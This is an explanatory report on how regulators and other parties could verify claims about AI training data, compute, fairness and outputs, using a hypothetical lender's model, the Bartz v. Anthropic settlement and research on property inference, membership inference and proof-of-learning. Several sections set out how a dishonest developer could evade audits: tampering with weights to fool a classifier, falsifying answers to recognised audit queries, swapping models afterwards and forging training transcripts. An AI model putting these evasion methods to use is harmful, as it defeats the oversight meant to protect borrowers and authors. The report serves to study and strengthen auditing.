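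If we ignore δ, which is normally tiny, one borrower's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1, which is a meaningful limit, but nearly 3,000 when ε = 8. A claim to have used differential privacy therefore means little unless the developer states ε. Differential privacy is also a property of the training procedure, not the weights. Ordinary training could in principle have produced the same weights, so a verifier needs evidence about the run itself. None of the laws above specifically requires this claim, but a lender might well make it to reassure borrowers or a bank buying its loans.

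The amount of computation used in training determines whether the frontier laws apply. A developer can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that capacity the run used, and the length of the run in seconds. A run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and used at 40% of capacity, reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. The training claims in Tan and colleagues' list would give a regulator the type of chip and the duration, but not the number of chips or how much of their capacity was used. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning of the same model towards the total, so one run's record may not be enough.

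### The finished model

Most claims about the model are test results. PAL*M's record of an evaluation states that metric = Eval(M, tokenizer, test data) and contains the hashes of all four. It has no separate entry for prompt wording or temperature, so the evaluation program has to set both and the verifier has to know which program ran. The AI Act will require the lender to document its tests and the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and to keep dated and signed test reports. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which are much harder to reduce to one number.

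Accuracy is simple to state precisely. It is the share of records in a stated test file for which the model's answer matches the recorded outcome. Fairness isn't, because it has several competing definitions. Duddu and colleagues use demographic parity as their example, which for the lender is

|P(refusal | woman) − P(refusal | man)|

A perfect lending model would refuse exactly those applicants who would have defaulted. If 23% of the women and 17% of the men in the test file would have defaulted, the model's refusal rates would differ by six percentage points, a difference called the parity gap. Its error rates would be zero for both groups, so it would be perfectly fair by another common measure. A lender could truthfully publish whichever figure looked better, and a regulator that accepted the claim "the model is fair" would not know which measure the lender had chosen.

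Robustness has a similar problem. Duddu and colleagues measure it on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly. In the two steps their record covers, a program creates altered versions of the test records, changing each by no more than a stated amount, and then measures the share that the model still gets right. The result holds for that method of attack and that amount of change. A test of this kind can refute the much stronger claim that no small change can fool the model, but it can't establish it.

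### Single outputs

When a lender refuses an application, the applicant may want to know whether the decision came from the model that the regulator examined. The claim to check is r = M(q), where M is that model, q is her application and r is the refusal. A signed record of all three would stop the lender from passing off another answer as the model's. Duddu and colleagues add that it would stop the lender from later denying that the answer was a response to her application.

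A chatbot's answer depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest question, so the record needs to cover both. PAL*M has a separate operation for this, which adds a hash of the session history to the record. Without that hash, a developer or a user in a dispute over dangerous advice could produce the final question and leave out the messages that led up to it.

Article 12 will require the lender's system to log events automatically. An ordinary log would help a regulator trace a decision, but the lender writes the log and could alter it. The article does not require cryptographic proof, so a lender could comply and still be unable to prove to the applicant which weights produced the decision.

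### Claims that a program can settle

A program can check some of these claims by computing a property from the relevant files, and it returns the same answer whoever runs it. Examples of such properties are the share of women in a dataset and a model's accuracy on a fixed test set. Duddu and colleagues call these properties computational. Where data came from and whether they suit a purpose are non-computational properties, which their system leaves to the organisations that certify datasets.

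No program can settle whether consent was lawful. A program can count the records whose consent field contains "yes" and check that each "yes" has a valid digital signature. But it can't determine whether the borrower understood what she was agreeing to, whether she could have refused without losing the loan, or whether a court would read "improving our services" to cover training a model. Similarly, for licences, a program can match every file against a supplier's signed list, but a lawyer has to decide whether the contract permits training.

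Most claims have a part that can be checked by computation and a part that can't, and it helps to separate them. For example, "we have lawful consent for every record" can be split into "every record has a signed consent form with text F" and "text F is sufficient in law". A technical attestation can cover the first statement without revealing the records, and an auditor or lawyer can give an opinion on the second after reading a single page instead of a million records. However, a developer can also use this split to avoid scrutiny, by proving the easy part precisely and saying little about the rest.

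Even a simple count is possible only if the relevant information was recorded. A lender can't prove the ethnic make-up of its data if the data have no field for ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process it, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended that permission, under the same safeguards, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The change makes it possible to check some fairness claims that couldn't be checked before, but only if developers already hold the information or choose to collect it.

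A program also cannot confirm a forecast. It can compute today whether a model scored 81% on a particular file, but not whether the model will be right about 81% of next year's applicants. Assessing the forecast is part of what ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls validation.

### Claims that something was left out

A developer can show that it trained a model on dataset D with one good record that ties the model to D, but to show that it did not train the model on a set of material X, it has to account for everything that influenced the weights. Signed records of training runs, however many there are, don't establish that X was excluded unless the verifier knows that the records are complete.

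A strong enough positive claim can supply that completeness. If the lender proves that M came from random starting weights, a stated recipe and D, with no other input, then I(M) is D, and a program can check the negative claim by searching D for anything in X. This is probably the best general strategy for negative claims, but it can fail in several places.

If the lender started from another developer's model M₀, then I(M) also includes I(M₀), and the lender needs the same proof from that developer and from whoever supplied that developer with a starting model. D may also contain text written by another model that had trained on X. Whether this counts as training on X depends on how the parties worded the claim. A recipe is a program, so it could contain data or download them during the run. Its hash would identify the program, but somebody has to read the program to check for this.

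Searching for X is also difficult. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, and even converting an e-book to plain text changes its hash. A program can instead look for long runs of words that occur in both files, but the developer has to choose a minimum length. A short minimum causes false alarms whenever one book quotes another, and a long one misses copies with many small differences. Whoever runs the search also needs X, or at least fingerprints of its text, which is a problem if X is illegal to possess.

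Some claims that sound positive are really claims that something didn't happen. "We trained on this dataset alone" means that the developer used no other data, and a claim to have stayed below 10²⁶ operations means that it did no additional training that would have reached that threshold. Records of training runs prove that the developer used at least a certain amount of computing power, but the regulator wants to know that the total stayed below the threshold. A developer that wanted to escape the frontier laws would have an incentive to show authentic records and leave some out.

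### The settlement over pirated books

The $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic includes a claim about training data, and accounts of the case differ on it. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the settlement covers about 482,000 works, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers announced in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic "certifies" in the agreement that it used no material from the two libraries in any commercial models. The headline of ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) described the books as "used to train the Claude chatbot".

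The parties' *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, and to send the authors' lawyers written certification of the deletion. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 19 August 2026, though Anthropic may keep files that other legal obligations require it to preserve. The certification covers only the deletion. Anthropic separately "represents" in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training corpus of any of its "commercially released large language models", but the clause attaches no evidence.

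Its wording is narrower than the press release suggests. It does not cover models that Anthropic trained for research or internal use and never released. "In the training corpus" may also be narrower than "used", since a developer could use books to test a model or to decide which other data to include. Because the sentence is in the past tense and dates from September 2025, it does not cover later models.

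Outsiders would find even this narrow claim hard to check. The court had earlier ruled that training on lawfully acquired books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that downloading and keeping the pirated copies was not. The agreement therefore allows Anthropic to keep its scans. If Anthropic bought and scanned a novel that was also in LibGen, and trained on the scan, the model might be able to recite passages from it. This would show that the novel was in the training data, but not which copy was used, unless the model repeated a distinctive error from the pirated version. The list of works covered by the settlement doesn't distinguish between copies either, because it identifies books by title, author, publisher and catalogue numbers, which are the same for bought and pirated copies.

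Real evidence would have to come from Anthropic's own records. For each released model, Anthropic would need to produce a list of all training files, including those for any earlier models whose weights or output it had used, and a record of purchase and scanning for each book on the list. It would also need to show that the list was complete. Searching the training files for the pirated text could help, but a search that found 99% of the pirated works could still miss about 4,800 of the 482,000. Destroying the pirated files protects the authors but makes the search harder, because it leaves Anthropic nothing to compare against unless it kept fingerprints of them.

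The claim of deletion is also a negative claim. A trusted mechanism could record that a program had erased certain files, but not that nobody had kept a copy on another machine. The authors therefore have to rely, for both statements, mainly on the legal risk to Anthropic of making a false one. The representation is in the clause by which the authors give up their past claims, so Anthropic would presumably face new litigation if it were false and somebody found out.

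### Legal sources, evidence and who holds it

The developer or its suppliers hold most of the evidence for these claims, whatever the law requires. A regulator can check the claims only if they share the evidence voluntarily, if the regulator has the power to demand it, or if some technical method can verify the claims without showing the regulator the evidence.

| Claim | Legal source and status in December 2026 | What would count as evidence | Who holds it |
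|---|---|---|---|
| 48% of the training records are women's | AI Act, Article 10; applies to the lender from 2 December 2027 | A count tied to the hash of the training file | Lender, data broker |
| The data came from these sources under these licences | AI Act, Article 53, and California's AB 2013; both apply now, to general-purpose and generative models respectively | Files matched to suppliers' signed lists; a legal opinion on the contracts | Developer, suppliers |
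| The developer left out certain works | AI Act, Article 53 (copyright policy), applies now; the representation in Bartz v. Anthropic | A complete list of inputs, including those of earlier models, and a search of it; purchase records | Developer, developers of earlier models |
| The model came from this recipe and these starting weights | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV; from 2 December 2027 | A record tying the model to its data, settings and starting weights | Lender, consultancy, developer of the general model |
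| Training used differential privacy with a stated ε | Not named in these laws | Evidence that the run followed the private procedure | Whoever ran the training |
| Training stayed below 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53, applies now; New York's RAISE Act, due on 1 January 2027 | A complete account of all runs, with chip numbers and usage | Developer, cloud company |
| The model reaches a stated accuracy, fairness or robustness | AI Act, Articles 11 and 15 and Annex IV; from 2 December 2027 | A score tied to the model, the test file and the test program | Lender, outside tester |
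| This decision came from this model | AI Act, Article 12 (logs only); from 2 December 2027 | A signed record of the input, model and output, with the history for a chat | Lender, and the applicant if she receives a copy |

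## What can a verifier learn from the finished model alone?

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit particular records, so the weights carry traces of those records. A lender's model trained on data with few women will have slightly different weights from one trained on balanced data, even if the training procedure is the same. A verifier can train a second model to recognise this difference from patterns across many weights, a technique called property inference. A single weight is not enough, because it also depends on the random starting values and the order of the records.

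Property inference began as an attack on privacy, in which an attacker tries to discover something about the training data that the model's owner would rather hide, such as the share of men. According to *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), Ateniese and colleagues introduced it on two older kinds of model, and Ganju and colleagues extended it to neural networks. Duddu and colleagues turned the attack into a check, in which the prover willingly hands over its weights. The verifier's task is harder than the attacker's because the verifier has to tell the required value from all others, while an attacker usually has to choose between only two, such as 50% and 80% men. It is also harder because the prover may have tampered with the weights.

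### Estimating the share of women from the weights

If the regulator requires about half the records to be women's, the check goes as follows:

1. The regulator obtains its own records from the same population, with each person's sex recorded.
2. It draws many training sets from them, some with no women, some with 10%, and so on up to 100%.
3. It trains a model on each set, with the same architecture as the lender's. These are called shadow models, and Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 of them.
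4. It takes the first-layer weights of each shadow model, because earlier research had found the traces clearest there, and trains a classifier to separate models that meet the requirement from those that don't. The order of the neurons in a layer makes no difference to a model's output, so the classifier has a design that ignores it.
5. It tries the classifier on further models and sets the pass mark so that one kind of error, false acceptance or false rejection, stays at 5%.
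6. It runs the classifier on the lender's first-layer weights.

Duddu and colleagues tested this on three datasets. For the US census data, a small three-layer network predicted income, and the property was the share of women or of white people. For X-rays of hands, an existing image model turned each X-ray into numbers, and a three-layer network used them to estimate the patient's age group. The property was the share of female patients. For a network of citations between computer science papers, a four-layer graph network predicted each paper's subject, and the property was the average number of links per paper.

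The classifier could seldom pick out one exact value. For exactly 50% women in the census data it scored 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team therefore widened most of the targets to include the neighbouring values, so that a claim of 50% women counted as true if the real share was 40%, 50% or 60%. Even then the results varied greatly:

| Required value | True claims rejected, with false acceptances held to 5% | False claims accepted, with false rejections held to 5% |
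|---|---|---|
| Citations: 9 links per paper | 0% | 1% |
| Citations: 13 links per paper | 22% | 15% |
| X-rays: 20% female | 4% | 4% |
| X-rays: 50% female | 47% | 35% |
| Census: no women | 0% | 0% |
| Census: 50% women | 87% | 77% |
| Census: 50% white | 90% | 85% |

The lender's 48% falls in the range where the method works worst, and its data resemble the census data more than X-rays or citations. If the regulator limited false acceptances to 5%, it would reject 87 of every 100 honest lenders. The method identified every census model trained on data with no women, so it could screen for gross failures, but it can't distinguish 48% from the 45% that a regulator might set as its minimum.

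The check takes little computing time for small models. On one graphics processor, training 1,000 shadow models took between 50 and 173 minutes, and training ten classifiers took between 6 and 200 minutes. The regulator can reuse the classifier to check the same requirement for every lender whose model has the same architecture. But if a model takes a week to train, training 1,000 shadow models like it would take 1,000 weeks on the same hardware.

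A verifier can also look for evidence about a language model's training data in the text the model generates. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, inferred properties of a medical dataset from models fine-tuned on it. One method examined text the model generated, and the other used shadow models and word frequencies. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* found that alignment, which is further training that shapes a model's behaviour, defends against this kind of inference. This helps protect privacy, but a dishonest prover could presumably use the same defence to hide the make-up of its data.

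### Provers that alter their weights

A dishonest lender can also attack the classifier by slightly changing its own model's first-layer weights so that they resemble those of a model trained on compliant data. It then retrains the later layers to recover any lost accuracy. Because the lender doesn't have the regulator's classifier, it builds an imitation and uses that to work out the weight changes.

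Duddu and colleagues tried this attack with changes of at most 8/255 (about 0.03) to each weight. On the citation data, every altered model passed, whatever the required value. Most of the lost accuracy could be recovered. The worst case was the X-ray model at 50% female, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. The census model at 50% women rose from 82% to 83%.

As a defence, they added altered models, labelled as failures, to the classifier's training examples. False acceptances of altered models fell to zero on the citation data and to 2% or less for six of the seven X-ray targets. The seventh stayed at 25%. On the census data, the rate remained above 5% for seven of the eleven targets for women and reached 35% for one of them. Duddu and colleagues conclude that the defence makes the method robust, but by their own 5% limit the census results don't support this. The defended classifier was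 also trained only on this kind of alteration, so a lender might find another kind that gets past it.

### Recomputing the claim on split data

The fallback that Duddu and colleagues propose ignores the traces and recomputes the claim from the data, without letting anyone see them. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number x into two shares that look random on their own:

x = x₁ + x₂ mod Q

"Mod Q" means keeping only the remainder after division by Q. Suppose Q is 1,000 and a woman's record has a 1 in the sex field. The lender might split the 1 into 637 and 364, which add up to 1,001 and leave a remainder of 1. It sends the first share to one server and the second to another. If each server adds up its shares for the whole column, the two totals together give the number of women, and neither server has learned the sex of anyone. (Real systems use a far larger Q, so that the count can't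 exceed it.)

The servers then train a model on the same shares, beginning from the lender's starting weights, which they also hold only as shares. Each server sends its part of the results to the regulator, which adds the parts to get the answer about the proportion of women and the new model's weights. The regulator feeds arbitrary inputs to this model and the one the lender submitted, and checks that the outputs agree. The lender can't use one file for the count and another for the training, because the servers use the same shares for both. If it supplied a false but compliant file for both, the new model would be trained on that file and should fail to match the lender's own.

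Duddu and colleagues use outside servers because a lender that took part in the computation could cheat. The final answer is a single bit, also split into two shares, so a lender that knew its data fell short could flip its own share and turn a "no" into a "yes". Protocols that prevent this exist but are much less efficient. Using servers means relying on two firms to follow the procedure and never pool what they hold, since adding their shares together would reveal every record. Duddu and colleagues suggest choosing separate companies that data-protection law prohibits from sharing the data.

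Counting takes only about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic between the servers. Training requires many multiplications, for which the servers have to exchange messages, and it took 1,081 to 2,110 seconds (18 to 35 minutes) and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes per prover. These figures are for very small networks. The team's software had no secure way to train graph networks, so they could not run the citation model.

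### Combining the two checks

A regulator can first run the check that needs less computation and keep the more demanding one for doubtful cases. For example, it could hold false acceptances at 5% and let rejected lenders appeal to the two servers, so that any honest lender that appeals is still accepted. But when the census data was 50% women, the defended classifier passed only 14% of honest provers. The other 86% would have to appeal, so the first check would save little computation.

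The other option is to hold false rejections at 5%, allow no appeals, and use the servers to re-check a random sample of the lenders that passed. If N lenders passed, z of them falsely, and the regulator re-checks n, the probability of catching exactly t false ones is

P(t) = C(z, t) · C(N − z, n − t) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that 100 lenders passed, 5 of them falsely, and the regulator re-checks 40:

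| False claims caught | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 7% | 26% | 35% | 23% | 7% | 1% |

With 40 re-checks, the regulator will most likely catch two of the five false claims, leaving three among the accepted. Duddu and colleagues use the most likely catch to estimate the remaining error, but the regulator has a one-in-three chance of catching fewer than two. To have a 95% chance of catching all five, it would need to re-check 99 of the 100. At the measured rates, the 40 re-checks would take between 12 and 23 hours and transfer between 9 and 58 terabytes.

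The formula also assumes that the regulator knows z, but the regulator has to estimate it from its own shadow models. If real lenders cheat more often or more skilfully than those models reflect, the estimate will be too low.

### Was this record in the training data?

Authors and borrowers usually care about one book or one loan record, and they can learn little about it from a dataset's overall make-up. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) posed the modern form of this question in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*: given a record and the ability to query a model, was the record in the training set? Answering it is called membership inference. The simplest method, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses as its first illustration, relies on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on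 the training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was one of them.

Some records have a low loss because they are easy to predict. Anyone who cites a low loss to accuse a developer of training on a record therefore has to show that the loss would rarely be this low if the developer had not used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can show this for a large commercial model. It would require retraining the model without the record, preferably many times, and outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the full training procedure and couldn't afford the computing power.

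Researchers have tried comparisons that need less computation. One measures the model's loss on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, which can't have been in the training set. But newer articles cover newer events, and a model may predict them worse for that reason alone. Another compares a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but on none of the books, would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because publishing the books changed the rest of the internet. The comparison with drafts therefore can't show whether a model was trained on the books or only on text about them.

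In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (October 2026) supplied the missing comparison for OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its initial training in the original order, but replaced 0.2% of the pieces of text with documents of their own. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length and difficulty, choosing one from each pair by coin flip. The institute's original model served as the version trained without the added documents.

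Even this ideal comparison found only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that threshold, 79% of accusations would be right if half of all disputed documents were really in the training data, but only 30% would be right if one in ten were. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of source raised the detection rate to 31%, but the team devised that analysis after fixing its main plan, and no outsider would have the ideal comparison model. Methods that use no comparison model did little better than guessing. Simply comparing the two models' predictions can also mislead, because training on some arXiv papers made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers. This effect improved predictions of papers the team had left out more than insertion itself improved predictions of the inserted papers.

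Evidence about a collection is much stronger, because small effects add up. With 13 matched pairs, a test that allowed 5% false alarms had an 80% chance of detecting that the team had trained on the inserted documents. The test needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before the final stage. Repetition also helps, and for papers that the team inserted several times, the detection rate at 1% false alarms passed 50% somewhere between four and eight copies. A publisher with thousands of articles might therefore be able to make a case when a single author couldn't, but it would still need similar articles that the developer certainly didn't use and a closely related model for comparison. It is unlikely to have both for a closed commercial model.

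Even strong evidence that a model was trained on a text may come from a different copy of that text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned language models on news articles, many of which appear on several sites with small changes. They set a test to give 1% false alarms for articles with no near-copies in the training data. When the exact article was absent but a near-copy was present, the test wrongly reported the article as present 99.7% of the time. If a tenth of absent articles had a near-copy in the data, the overall false alarm rate would be about 11%. Removing close duplicates before training did not solve the problem, because the looser copies that remained had much the same effect. The test was still good at showing that the model had seen some version of the text, but the disputed point in Anthropic's statement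 about the pirate libraries is which version was used.

Courts have so far ruled without such tests. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that the 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence from the model. In the first, a publisher adds a random string, such as a nine-digit number, to each article before releasing it. Later it measures the model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives it might have drawn. If the developer never used the article, the real number's loss is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the k lowest of X losses is at most k/X. A test that flags the article when the real number ranks in the lowest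 1% therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 1%, without retraining the model. Watermarking works similarly, but spreads the random signal through the choice of words. Both methods require the data's owner to act before the developer collects the data, and a developer that found the added strings could delete them.

The third kind is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt. There are so many plausible continuations that chance is not a credible explanation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this as evidence against DeepSeek v1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. It draws conclusions only about the extracted passages, not whole books.

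All three can support an accusation, but none can clear a developer. In the OLMo experiment, the main test missed 96% of the documents the model had trained on once, so failing to detect a work is very weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

### When the lender recognises the test

A regulator without access to the weights may only be able to submit loan applications and read the decisions. If the lender knows which applications come from the regulator, it can answer those differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements that came up.

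The lender can pass the audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose that it refuses 23% of women and 17% of men, and that the regulator tolerates a gap of two percentage points and submits 200 applications from each group. To reduce the apparent gap from six points to two, the lender has to change at least 0.04 × 200 = 8 of its 400 answers. For example, it could report eight of the 46 refused women as approved. The regulator can't detect this without another source of information. As *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) puts it, the audit then establishes the compliance "of the interface, not the platform".

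The regulator needs some answers that the lender doesn't know it has. It could, for example, submit a few applications through the public website, as an ordinary customer would, and repeat them in the audit. Let k be the number of these control questions, q the chance that the lender fails to recognise one, and m the number of changed answers out of n. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one changed answer as

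1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

If q = 0.8 and eight of 400 answers have changed, five control questions would expose the lender 8% of the time, and 50 would do so 55% of the time.

Knowing the right answers can also help. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers a regulator that has records of past applications with known outcomes and is suspicious of answers that stray too far from them. The check is useless if the lender has the same records, because the lender can always construct answers that look both fair and plausible. If the records are secret, the regulator can detect large manipulations, but small ones may still pass as ordinary errors, since even an unmanipulated model is sometimes wrong.

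Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the questions instead. The lender answers a larger set of, say, 2,000 applications and commits to the answers. The regulator then retrieves 400 of its choice using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the lender from learning which ones it took. In their experiments, this often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection. The lender now has to change 40 of 2,000 answers instead of 8 of 400, but the proportion is the same, and so is the chance of hitting a control question. Detection improves only because the lender can't be sure which 400 the regulator will draw and has to change extra answers as a safety margin. The calculation uses a margin large enough to pass with a stated probability, but a careful lender might manage with a smaller one, which would reduce the gain.

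### Switching models after the audit

A lender can answer every question truthfully and still evade the audit by replacing the model afterwards. The regulator could repeat its old questions, so the new model has to give the same answers to those, but it can behave differently on everything else. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the regulator better than random sampling, because one answer places no limit on the others. In the paper's experiments, simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the larger datasets, while models built from decision trees allowed almost the maximum possible on two of the three datasets.

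Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness an audit of limited size must leave possible. Take 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and an audited model that refuses exactly 20% of each. A lender that wanted the largest possible gap would approve the 1,000 refused men and refuse the 4,000 approved women, a total of 5,000 changes. An audit of B cases can block at most B of these, and with equal groups the gap can still grow by

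(5,000 − B) / 5,000

After an audit of 400 cases, the new model could have a gap of 92 percentage points. The regulator would have to choose 5,000 cases, half the total, to rule out any increase.

This is a worst case, and a lender that refused nearly every woman would soon attract complaints. Verma and colleagues also found that real models, which can't fit every pattern of answers, produced smaller gaps than the formula allows. Applicants would find a return to the six-point gap much harder to notice. The regulator could catch it by auditing again with new questions that the lender didn't recognise, or prevent it by freezing the model before testing it. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists another defence, replacing the questions with a cryptographic proof of fairness.

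## Can a verifier check training by running it again?

A finished model gives a regulator only weak evidence of how the lender trained it. The lender can provide much better evidence if it logs the training run as it happens. Training is a long series of steps, and in each one a program takes a small batch of records and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that batch. In a check called replay, anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the weights the lender reported.

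### The acceptance rule

Most later work on replay builds on a scheme from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. One of their aims was to settle ownership disputes, in which a thief and a developer both say that they trained the same model. The prover hands over a training transcript. It contains a checkpoint saved every k steps, a list of the records in each batch, hashes of those records, and the settings. The verifier then works through the transcript:

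1. It runs a statistical test on the starting weights to see whether they look random. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a transcript of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each epoch (one pass over the data).
3. For each of these segments, it loads the first checkpoint, W(t), and repeats the k steps on the listed records. This gives its own version of the next checkpoint, W′(t+k).
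4. It accepts the transcript if, for every segment it replayed,

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights, and δ is the tolerance. The verifier picks the largest weight changes because honest training tends to proceed in small steps, while a prover who took shortcuts would probably leave large jumps.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much computation as honest training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that later work showed forged transcripts can pass the check with less computation than honest training.

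### Why the tolerance can't be zero

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds the 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into thousands of parts, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. Even one GPU may change the order between runs, because the software first tries several methods and uses whichever is fastest at that moment.

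These differences are tiny at first but grow during training. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image classifier, using the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. They measured how far the repeated model was from the original, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. After one step the distance was 0.001. After the full run of 78,000 steps it was 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. PyTorch, the standard training software, has a deterministic setting that removes some of the variation. It cut the distance to 0.569 for this model but didn't help with a larger one.

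A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from comparing only the final weights. It has to replay short segments, each from its own checkpoint, so that rounding errors don't build up. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers already do, kept the error well below 1.

The right tolerance also depends on the hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replayed single training steps of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The largest error was about 10⁻⁸ on the GPU model used for the original training and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. With deterministic settings, these errors became zero and 10⁻⁶. Number formats with fewer digits, which developers use to speed up training, made the error up to about 1,000 times larger. A regulator that set δ at 10⁻⁸ after testing its own GPU would reject an honest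 lender that had trained on a different model of GPU. Raising δ to avoid this would give dishonest lenders more room to cheat.

### Can a developer deny having used a record?

A dishonest developer could try to use that allowance for rounding differences to deny what it trained on. Suppose a borrower has evidence that the lender trained on her record without permission. The lender might produce a transcript that keeps the true checkpoints but replaces her record with other people's. If the substitute records lead to almost the same weights, the lender can blame the remaining difference on rounding. Researchers call this data forging, and several earlier papers had argued that it would undermine any attempt to prove what a model was trained on.

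Suliman and colleagues tested the published forging methods on networks with up to 5.7 million weights. When a method had to replace a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error in two of the three number formats tested, and about 100 times in the third, which was the least precise. A verifier with a well-chosen tolerance would easily detect errors that large. When a method had to replace only one record in a large batch, the error was sometimes close to the rounding error and sometimes thousands of times larger, depending on the record and the stage of training. Since a record is usually used once per epoch, the developer would have to replace it successfully each time.

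So with the methods known in 2024, a developer can't plausibly deny which data it trained on if the verifier has measured rounding errors on the right hardware. Better methods may exist. Suliman and colleagues showed that, for simple networks, infinitely many different batches may produce exactly the same update. Most of these batches are not valid data (an image can't have a pixel brightness of −3.7, for example). Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible.

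### Records left out and records added

Checking training data for a regulator is harder than settling who owns a model. A thief forges a transcript to avoid the expense of training, so an ownership check is good enough if forging costs more than training. A developer that has broken a rule already has the true transcript, and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide the violation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes this point in proposing a way to check very large training runs, including runs in rival countries. Under the proposal, AI chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that accounted for those weights.

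Shavit gave four reasons why inspectors couldn't simply repeat the whole run. The developer would not want to reveal its data and weights, the rerun would take as much computation as the original, rounding would make the results diverge, and the developer might construct a second transcript that ended in the same weights. He defined the method inspectors would need, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, but left it as an open problem.

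Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then took on a slightly easier version, which covers the data but not the training settings. They call it Proof-of-Training-Data. To reduce the amount of replay, they used the fact that a model briefly does better on records it has just seen. For a record d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

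In the experiments, M for a record was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then fell. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint reflects the records listed just before it. This only requires running the model, which takes much less computing power than training it.

The verifier can also use M to detect records that the developer listed but never used. It calculates how much M rose during a segment for the listed records and for held-out ones, then finds the cutoff that 10% of the held-out records fall below. Suppose only 1% of the records the model trained on fall below that cutoff. If the developer skipped half of the listed records, the share of listed records below the cutoff would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

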